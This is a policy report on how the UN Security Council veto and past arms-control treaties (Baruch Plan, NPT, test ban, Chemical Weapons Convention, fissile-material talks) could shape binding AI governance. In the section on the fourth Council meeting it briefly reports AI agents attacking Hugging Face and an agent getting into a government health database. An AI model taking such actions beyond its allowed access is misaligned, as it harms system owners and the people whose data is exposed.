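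The Council has much stronger powers under Chapter VII. It must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures (Article 40), order economic and other measures short of force (Article 41), or authorise military action if it considers measures short of force inadequate (Article 42). Article 25 requires all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty overrides their obligations under other treaties.

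Suppose inspectors reported that a country was training a model its developers could not control. The Council could call for a pause while experts investigated, then order all states to stop selling chips to the country and to cut its data links. As a last resort, it could authorise an attack on the data centre.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that the power to define one is therefore inseparable from the interests of the five states with a veto. The Council has stretched the term before, as in 2014, when it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. A dangerous AI system could probably qualify too, and military AI fits the term more easily. In 2025, Pakistan's defence minister told the Council that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed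 state had used autonomous weapons against another (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Council thus has enough legal authority to act on AI if the permanent five let it.

### What a veto can stop

| Decision | What it needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as holding a meeting on AI | Nine of 15 votes | Nobody |
| Substantive, such as sanctions or a binding rule | Nine votes and no veto | Each of the permanent five |
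| Recommendation on settling a dispute peacefully | The same, but parties to the dispute must abstain | Each of the permanent five that is not a party |
| Presidential statement, which does not bind | Agreement of all 15 members | Any member |

Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members on substantive matters. Since 1946 the Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, although a literal reading of the article would block them. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution on AI can therefore abstain and let it pass without endorsing it.

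The duty to abstain does not apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

Elected members have much less influence. If all five permanent members vote yes, a resolution still needs votes from at least four of the ten elected members, who can provide them in 848 combinations. Any permanent member could defeat the resolution in all 848 by switching to no, while a given elected member could do so in only 84. Seven elected members can block a resolution together, but they would need to coordinate.

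A veto cannot keep AI off the agenda, because agenda votes are procedural. In December 2014 China and Russia voted against discussing human rights in North Korea and lost by 11 votes to 2. Supporters of a larger role for the Council might also try to create a fact-finding group on AI by a procedural vote, since the UN Charter's article on subsidiary bodies is under the heading "Procedure". The Council set up a subcommittee on Laos this way in 1959, over Soviet opposition. But permanent members have long claimed a second veto over whether a question is procedural, and the Laos case remains an exception.

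### Four meetings on AI

Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks on 18 July 2023. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly called for global governance of the technology because "AI knows no borders", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against its use for censorship and repression. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting, which the United Nations programme described as a signature event of the US presidency of the Council.

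By the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, the United States had changed its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". South Korea, which convened the meeting, had asked states to consider what role the Council should have. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that states disagreed on this. It thought the Council needed a narrower focus, because speakers had covered topics as varied as peacekeeping, disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Slovenia suggested regular briefings, which a veto could not block.

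On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement with Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member to sign. The four states recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace, promised to keep following AI's implications for peace, and said that states must follow international law when using AI. The Stimson Center points out that they took no position on how to govern AI, which reflected disagreement over whether the Council should have any part in governing it.

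France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and on the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told members these risks were serious enough for the Council and not only for economy or technology ministries.

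| State | Position in 2023 and 2024 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Convened the 2024 meeting and supported cooperation based on international law | The Council should share good practice; no global regulation |
| China | Supported cooperation | Wants a global system of governance, based on consensus |
| Russia | Considered the Council the wrong forum | The same |
| France | Supported cooperation based on international law | AI risks fall within the Council's remit; wants a global mechanism |
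| United Kingdom | Convened the 2023 meeting and called for global governance | Wants safe AI, transparent companies and preparation for accidents |

The American position changed more than any other. Kratsios said in 2026 that dialogue in the Council and elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. He did not object to the Council discussing AI but wanted it to help governments build their own expertise, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

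China has moved the other way, at least in its public statements. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global system "as soon as possible", with institutions to protect international peace and security, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking to preserve their technological edge through monopoly. But a system based on consensus would let China block whatever it disliked, and in the published accounts of his speech, Fu does not say that the Council should run it. Beijing risks little by making such proposals while Washington rejects them.

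RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected that Western states dominate the Council and that it has too few members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. He wanted the expert group in Geneva to discuss military AI and a separate UN body to discuss cyberattacks. The complaint about representation is fair, but it explains little of Russia's position, because Russia could veto any Western resolution. It cannot stop Western members from calling Council meetings on AI and choosing the speakers, whereas in Geneva it can also obstruct the proceedings.

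Britain's position is less definite than its role in 2023 suggests. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued in 2026 that people would get AI's full benefits only if it was regulated. Their summary of his speech mentions no specific role for the Council.

Public reports of the four meetings do not mention a draft resolution on AI. The Geneva Graduate Institute noted after the 2024 meeting that the Council had passed no resolution on military AI, and RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the 2026 meeting ended without an agreement. A government may have circulated a draft in private, but the Council appears never to have voted on one, so no permanent member has had an opportunity to veto one.

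The veto can still explain part of this silence. Governments seldom propose a resolution that they expect a permanent member to veto, unless they want to embarrass that member. Wording on technology can cause disagreement even in a text about something else. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that in September members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks over which groups to name and what to say about new technology.

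### A binding rule for every state

Resolution 1540 is the best precedent for using the Council to make states pass laws. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to running a network that had sold nuclear technology abroad. That April the Council unanimously ordered every state to outlaw the making, acquisition and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors. States also had to secure related materials and control their export. A committee collects states' reports and helps them find assistance, but it cannot punish those that fail to comply.

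Pakistan, then an elected member, questioned the Council's right to legislate for the world. It voted yes after the sponsors gave assurances that the resolution did not itself authorise enforcement.

A similar resolution on AI could oblige states to make developers test powerful models before release, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It could also require data centres to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. At the September meeting, Amodei called for international agreements on several of these measures and for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Such a ban partly exists, because Resolution 1540 requires states to forbid non-state actors from developing biological weapons by any means. The resolution also covers technology that could help design such weapons if a state puts that technology on its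 export control list, so governments could start controlling some AI models without a new resolution.

The great advantage of this approach is that it needs no ratification. For an AI treaty to work, the United Arab Emirates, India and every other possible host of a forbidden training run would have to be persuaded to join. A Council resolution would bind them all on the day it passed, though some might not comply. Nearly all states have reported at least once on how they carry out Resolution 1540, but many still lack some of the laws it requires. An AI developer looking for lax rules might need only one country with similar gaps.

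The resolution would also have a large gap if it copied the 2004 definition of a non-state actor, someone "not acting under the lawful authority" of a state. That definition covers terrorists and would cover a careless company, but it would leave out a government's own project and probably a company working for that government. The resolution could therefore reduce misuse without slowing the race between the United States and China.

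The permanent five would also have to accept rules for their own leading companies, whereas in 2004 they were regulating smugglers and terrorists, whom all five feared. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios told the Council that Americans' own representatives would legislate for them and that other countries should do the same. A resolution of this kind would let national legislatures draft the laws, but the Council would decide what the laws had to cover, which he seems to oppose. China might also object to a duty to protect models from theft, because Fu called for more open-source AI and a company cannot keep an open model secret. Russia insists that each state choose its own forms of human control.

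A resolution limited to AI and biological weapons would have the best chance of adoption. Sponsors could present it as an update of Resolution 1540, which all five permanent members have already agreed to. Neither the United States nor Russia has said it would accept even this.

### Endorsing promises already made

Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposed an easier approach in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The permanent five would each promise never to use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. A resolution would then endorse these promises and call on the other nuclear-armed states to do the same. It would also ask all states to declare that they would keep humans responsible for decisions to use force.

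Cleobury's model is the "negative security assurances" in Resolutions 984 (1995) and 1887 (2009). The permanent five had promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that gave them up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with some exceptions, and the Council recorded the promises. He argues that an AI resolution would add "some level of legally binding commitment" and that the Council could agree on it fairly quickly.

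The added commitment would probably be small. A resolution creates clear obligations where the Council "decides" something, but Resolution 984 only "takes note with appreciation" of the promises. Under the resolution, the Council would also act immediately if anyone used nuclear weapons against a protected state, but an attacker with a permanent seat could veto that action. Cleobury concedes that states can ignore Council resolutions and that calling on a state to do something is weaker than a treaty obligation.

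The first promise he suggests also seems broader than the nuclear powers would accept, judging by the Western votes against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command. A pledge that humans will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons is more likely to succeed, because all of the permanent five except Russia have already made one. Russia could let the Council resolution pass by abstaining.

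Cleobury's other option is a joint statement by the leaders of the permanent five, like their January 2022 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. This would avoid the dispute over the Council's role, and the nuclear dialogue that China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen would be a natural place to prepare it. Outsiders could not check compliance with either option. A Russian signature would be new, but the practical gain would be small unless the states also explained how they kept humans in charge.

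### How Russia ended the North Korea panel

Even a binding resolution may depend on later votes. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions with no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate violations, and it had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The panel closed at the end of April.

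Russia had also proposed an end date for the sanctions and said they no longer suited the situation. It had a more immediate interest as well, because the panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with arms for its war in Ukraine. Buying those arms would violate the sanctions.

The sanctions remained in force because lifting them would require a resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. Tightening them is just as hard. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed new measures after North Korean missile tests. The veto therefore favors whatever outcome follows when the Council does not act. The sanctions continued without renewal, but the panel needed renewing, so a veto ended it.

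In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries created their own monitoring team, which has published reports on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and its cyberattacks. But the Council gave the team no mandate, so the UN does not require other states to help it, and Russia and China can dismiss its findings as the work of North Korea's opponents.

AI inspectors would be vulnerable in the same way if their mandate expired every year. Their work would probably last decades and might at some point embarrass a permanent member. An open-ended mandate would be safer but harder for the permanent five to accept at the start. The Council would also need to settle the inspectors' funding and staff in the first resolution, or a hostile member could obstruct them later.

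### Snapback and the 2025 dispute over Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual default, in which a veto blocks sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231, but any state in the deal could complain of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council would then have 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Russia could not protect Iran with a veto under this "snapback" procedure, because a veto would only stop the Council from keeping the sanctions lifted.

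| Measure | If the Council adopts nothing | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea sanctions | They continue | Keeps them in place |
| North Korea panel | It closes | Ends the monitoring |
| Iran sanctions relief after a complaint | It ends after 30 days | Ends the relief |

The United States made the first attempt to use snapback in August 2020. The Trump administration had left the deal in 2018 but claimed that it could still complain because Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members disagreed, and the Council took no action on the complaint.

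Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, filed a complaint on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's large stock of highly enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the snapback option would have expired.

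Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and had skipped its steps for settling disputes. Russia and China said they did not recognise the sanctions as restored. The Europeans replied that they had followed the resolution, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force. The European reading fits the resolution better, since the text makes the return of sanctions depend on a complaint and a vote, but no court has ruled on the dispute.

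Snapback removed the formal veto but left China with a de facto one, because China bought most of Iran's exported oil and sanctions do much less damage if the largest customer ignores them. The restored sanctions still had some effect, because banks, insurers and governments that follow UN rules had to respond.

An AI agreement could apply the same procedure to states that receive chips in return for accepting limits. If a member complained that one of these states had broken its promises, the state's access to chips would end after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue it. But a single permanent member could then complain without good reason and veto the resolution to continue access. The members could reduce this danger by requiring two complaints from different sides, or a finding by inspectors, before the 30 days began. Either condition would also slow the response to a real violation,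 and a training run may take only about three months.

### Enforcement after a veto

None of these designs would let the Council punish a permanent member. In 2015 Russia and China accepted snapback for Iran, but no permanent member has accepted such an arrangement for itself. The United States sought a nuclear agreement without a veto over punishment in 1946 but did not get one. If the United States or China broke an AI limit, it could veto both a Council finding of a threat to the peace and any sanctions.

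The other members could still call a meeting and record the violation. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they used a procedural vote to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, which condemned the invasion but could not order sanctions. Individual governments could impose their own sanctions without the Council, as many did against Russia. For AI, that would mean withholding chips, machines or market access.

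If a state other than the United States or China built a forbidden AI system, the Security Council's response would depend largely on who protects that state. Russia, France and Britain have their own vetoes. The United States has vetoed dozens of resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia has shown that it will weaken sanctions on North Korea when it needs North Korean help. India has no such reliable protector, but the Council has treated it cautiously. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council unanimously told them to stop their programmes but imposed no sanctions, and both kept their weapons.

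The Gulf states are more exposed if Washington supports the limit. The United States could cut off their supply of American chips alone, so the Council would mainly serve to oblige China not to replace them. Beijing would have to agree to that, and probably would only if it already wanted the limit. The Council could therefore help the United States and China impose on others an agreement the two had already made.

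Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, Russia, France and Britain would each have to vote yes or abstain for the Security Council to adopt it, and each could ask for something in return. They would get less if Washington and Beijing could enforce the limit without a resolution.

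## How earlier arms-control treaties distributed blocking power

Governments have argued since 1946 about whether a great power should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking an arms agreement. They have also had to decide who can keep a treaty from entering into force, who can block changes to it, and who can stop an inspection. Four nuclear cases and one chemical weapons case show the results of these choices.

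### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium supplies. It would own or manage the dangerous plants, license and inspect the others, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also asked governments to set penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants.

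Any permanent member could have vetoed penalties for violations in the Security Council, so Baruch demanded an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." His main argument was that a long debate in the Council could use up much of the warning time. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant might need 12 months or less.

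The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto.

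The American and Soviet plans each placed the early risk on the other side. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first, losing its lead without knowing whether Soviet scientists were secretly building their own. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors first, showing the only nuclear power where its factories were and then trusting that power to disarm.

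The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. President Harry Truman, in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. But the vote was not binding, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientific advisers to the U.S. government, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most.

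A compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Removing the veto would also have changed less than Baruch implied, because forcing the Soviet Union to comply could have meant war under any voting rules.

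An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same dispute about who acts first. If the United States offered to stop training larger models only after China had opened its data centres, China would ask what would make the Americans keep their side. Smaller, matched steps would reduce the risk. If each side must give up something worth 100 to it, the side that goes first could lose all 100 to a cheating partner. With ten equal exchanges, it could lose only 10 before it noticed and stopped. This works for data centres, which can be opened one at a time, but less well for a secret that a state can reveal only once.

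### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) codified the inequality that the Soviet Union had resisted in 1946. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and these are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament.

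The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was easy to bring into force but is very hard to change. It needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states, so it could take effect in 1970 even though France and China did not join until 1992. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the later test-ban talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that the NPT would probably never have taken effect if it had required every state with nuclear capabilities to ratify.

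Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a majority of all parties to approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member board at the time. With 191 parties, an amendment needs at least 96 votes, but France alone could block one that the other 190 supported. Even an approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

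States without nuclear weapons once had leverage because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could expire. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a majority of parties could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. By agreeing only to short extensions, these states could have repeatedly threatened to end the treaty if the nuclear powers did not disarm. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for commitments that included completing a test-ban treaty by 1996. Since then, their only comparable threat has been to leave the treaty.

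Their weaker position was apparent at the NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026. These conferences meet about every five years and customarily adopt their conclusions by consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, despite quarrelling with one another. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included passages on not using nuclear weapons first and on pausing the production of material for bombs. A reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons was also removed, but the account does not name the states that objected to it.

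A dispute over Iran then prevented agreement on what remained. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never put the text forward, so he could say that nobody had blocked it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that his decision spared states a public confrontation.

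The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball recall that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. Iran's objection in 2026 had the same effect as those of the two largest nuclear powers. But each veto stopped only a political statement, and the treaty's obligations stayed in force. The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031.

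A similar bargain on AI would let a few states keep the most capable systems and offer everyone else access to safer ones. It would lack a simple entry test like the 1967 date, because no single visible event marks when a state has developed frontier AI. An amendment rule like the NPT's would do more harm in an AI treaty than it does in the NPT. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years to keep the same systems out of reach, and a state with a veto over amendments could block each reduction.

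### The test ban and its 44 required states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block it, and then wrote more vetoes into the treaty.

UNIDIR traces this to a dispute over which states had to ratify before the treaty took effect. Australia and Indonesia suggested requiring any 60 states, and Japan any 30. The United States wanted the required states to include all five nuclear-weapon states. It also suggested that if the treaty had not taken effect after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining conditions. Britain, China and Russia also wanted India, Israel and Pakistan bound from the start, and opposed any waiver.

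Explicitly naming those eight states caused trouble, partly because it might seem to recognise India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers. The Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, therefore looked for a neutral list that would include them. He first used the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories, but India withdrew its stations. He then chose the 44 states that took part in the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996 and had nuclear reactors, according to IAEA lists.

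India had said for months that it would not join the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without a timetable for eliminating all nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". On 8 August she proposed that the treaty enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, and warned that India would otherwise block the text. It did so on 20 August, when the American ambassador called India "insincere", RFE/RL (1996) reported. India and Iran then stopped the conference from sending the General Assembly even a procedural report that left out the treaty text.

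Australia took the text of the nuclear test ban treaty directly to the UN General Assembly. Its ambassador, Richard Butler, regretted that "it had to be done this way", according to IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996). The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty later used the same route.

India could no longer veto the treaty's adoption, but it could now veto its entry into force, a power it had tried to avoid. This veto is formal because it comes from the treaty's text, although UNIDIR calls it a "de facto power of veto".

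The British government thought a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Instead, Pakistan voted for the treaty but refused to sign until its regional situation allowed, which other governments took to mean until India signed. After President Clinton spoke to Prime Minister John Major in late June, the British government told its negotiators to be more flexible, but it was too late. Russia's demand may have been partly a bluff. A former US official recalled a Russian memo suggesting that the five nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves. If the memo existed, Russia might have dropped the condition that Ramaker accepted.

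The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Nine of them still have not, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory body, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

| Position | Required states |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
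| Withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate refused its consent to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia withdrew its ratification to "mirror" the American position. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the number of ratifying states to 179, but it did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force because Tonga is not one of the states whose ratification is required.

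A clause that requires all 44 states to ratify is hard to satisfy even when each state is likely to ratify. If each has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, it would be about 93 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, and in this case the links between them made ratification by all 44 harder, because Pakistan waited for India and Russia followed the United States.

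The treaty has still had some effect. The world has seen fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. By the end of 2025 the preparatory body had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations, including one in China that year, but the body cannot carry out compulsory on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. The informal restraint on testing also looks less secure now, because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume tests.

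States could likewise start monitoring data centres before an AI treaty took effect. But they might not get the same restraint, because a training run doesn't produce seismic waves that can be detected thousands of kilometres away, as a nuclear explosion does. An AI treaty that required every state with large data centres to ratify would give a veto to governments that could not build a frontier system. A treaty without the United States and China would have little effect, so its drafters have good reason to require ratification by those two. They could also require ratification by states that hold a set share of the world's remaining compute, and let the parties waive that condition if one state held out.

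### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, was much easier to bring into force because it needed ratification by any 65 states. The United States therefore couldn't block it by holding out, as it could have if the convention had required ratification by a list of named states that included it. Once 65 ratifications were in sight, the Clinton administration could put pressure on the Senate by warning that the convention would start without the United States, which would then lose posts and influence in the new organisation. The Senate consented in April 1997, days before the convention took effect.

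Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The request goes to the convention's 41-member Executive Council, which can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote.

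Under the chemical convention, an accused state can stop an inspection only if 31 other governments on the 41-member council, a three-quarters majority, vote to block it. An abstention therefore helps the accuser. The test-ban treaty would instead require at least 30 votes in favour of an inspection on a 51-member council, a rule China insisted on. An inspection with 15 supporters and all other members opposed would go ahead under the chemical convention but fail under the test ban.

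No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The convention's secretariat still prepares for one, as OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for technical help, but did not request an inspection in Russia. Accusers probably fear that inspectors will find nothing, that the search will reveal how they got their information, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return. The OPCW's Executive Council can also consider charging the accuser some of the costs if it finds the request abusive.

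The possibility of an inspection may deter some violations, even though no state has requested one. But because there have been no requests, nobody knows how a major power would respond. The accused state is also allowed to protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the convention, and it could dispute which ones qualify.

The reversed vote would suit inspections of data centres, where a minority friendly to the accused state could otherwise delay inspectors until a training run had finished. But the chemical convention's timetable is too slow for software. Its verification annex gives the accused state up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and an operator could move or delete a model in far less time. Inspectors would need records made before the request that the operator could not alter. The reversed vote also covers only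 fact-finding. Punishing a serious violation could still require the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch objected to remains.

### Pakistan and the fissile-material talks

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to ban its production for weapons. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on the treaty, but Pakistan then prevented them from starting, and they had still not begun by 2025.

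Pakistan's stated objection is that a ban on new production of fissile material would leave existing stocks alone and lock in an advantage for India, so it wants a treaty to cover those stocks too. It also points to a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main nuclear exporters, to allow civilian nuclear trade with India. Pakistan argues that India can now import uranium for its power stations and so keep more of its own for weapons.

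India and Pakistan have arsenals of about the same size, with roughly 180 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads in 2025, so Pakistan's objection is mainly about what India could build later, which makes it harder to prove or dismiss. Pakistan also gains time to produce more fissile material while the talks are blocked. In 1996 its ambassador had attacked India for vetoing a "vital disarmament measure which has virtually universal support", a criticism other governments could later have made of Pakistan.

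Supporters of a ban used the General Assembly to set up expert groups, which reported in 2015 and 2018, but they did not move the negotiations elsewhere as Australia had done with the test ban in 1996, when a finished text was already available. They had no such text. A treaty without Pakistan would also do little about its rivalry with India, which would be unlikely to stop production alone. Other states may also be content to let Pakistan take the blame. China, for example, has never officially declared an end to its production for weapons, unlike the other four recognised nuclear powers.

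China could make Pakistan's argument about AI, since a freeze on both superpowers would preserve the United States' lead in models and its much larger stock of chips. Including existing chips in the limit would partly answer the objection but would require a much larger concession from the United States. If the negotiating body required consensus even to open talks, the state that was behind could block them before anyone could offer it better terms.

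### The five cases compared

| Case | Clause or vote | Who gained blocking power | Result | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No veto over punishment; the United States disarms last | The Soviet Union kept its veto | No agreement | Exchange concessions in small, matched steps |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Amendments need all five nuclear powers and all parties on the IAEA board | Mainly the five nuclear powers | In force since 1970, never amended | Make technical limits easier to update |
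| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states must ratify | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years | Name very few states and allow a waiver |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters of the Council must vote to stop an inspection | No single state | No known request | Let inspections proceed by default |
| Fissile-material talks | Consensus needed to start | Every member; Pakistan used it | No negotiations by 2025 | Address existing advantages early |

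The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force quickly without requiring ratification by every important state, and both kept gaining members afterwards. But they also succeeded partly because the NPT let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons, and most governments that joined the chemical convention had little use for chemical weapons. Lenient entry-into-force requirements would not by themselves persuade a state to give up AI systems it considered essential.

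### Where the nuclear comparison fails for AI

Fujimoto and Benz warn that the private companies driving AI development may undervalue national interests as they compete. These companies could also oppose an AI treaty domestically, a kind of opposition the Baruch Plan hardly faced. A president who agreed to a training cap would restrict some of the country's most valuable businesses, which could lobby the legislature to reject the agreement.

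Civilian uses are harder to separate from harmful ones in AI than in nuclear technology, though the difference is one of degree. Baruch warned that the line between dangerous and harmless nuclear work was not "hard and fast" and would need regular review. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, and power stations need much less enrichment than most bombs. No measurement separates an AI model's civilian uses from its harmful ones. Offering civilian technology in return for restraint, as the NPT does, is therefore riskier with AI, because the technology offered may be what the treaty is meant to limit.

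A promise to give up an existing AI model is hard to rely on because the model can be copied. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have disposed of its bombs, and rebuilding them would have required factories and scarce material. A company that deletes a model may keep a copy on a few storage drives, and a thief or former employee may have another. Limits on future training are easier to enforce than the destruction of existing models, so an AI treaty would probably have to leave some dangerous systems in place.

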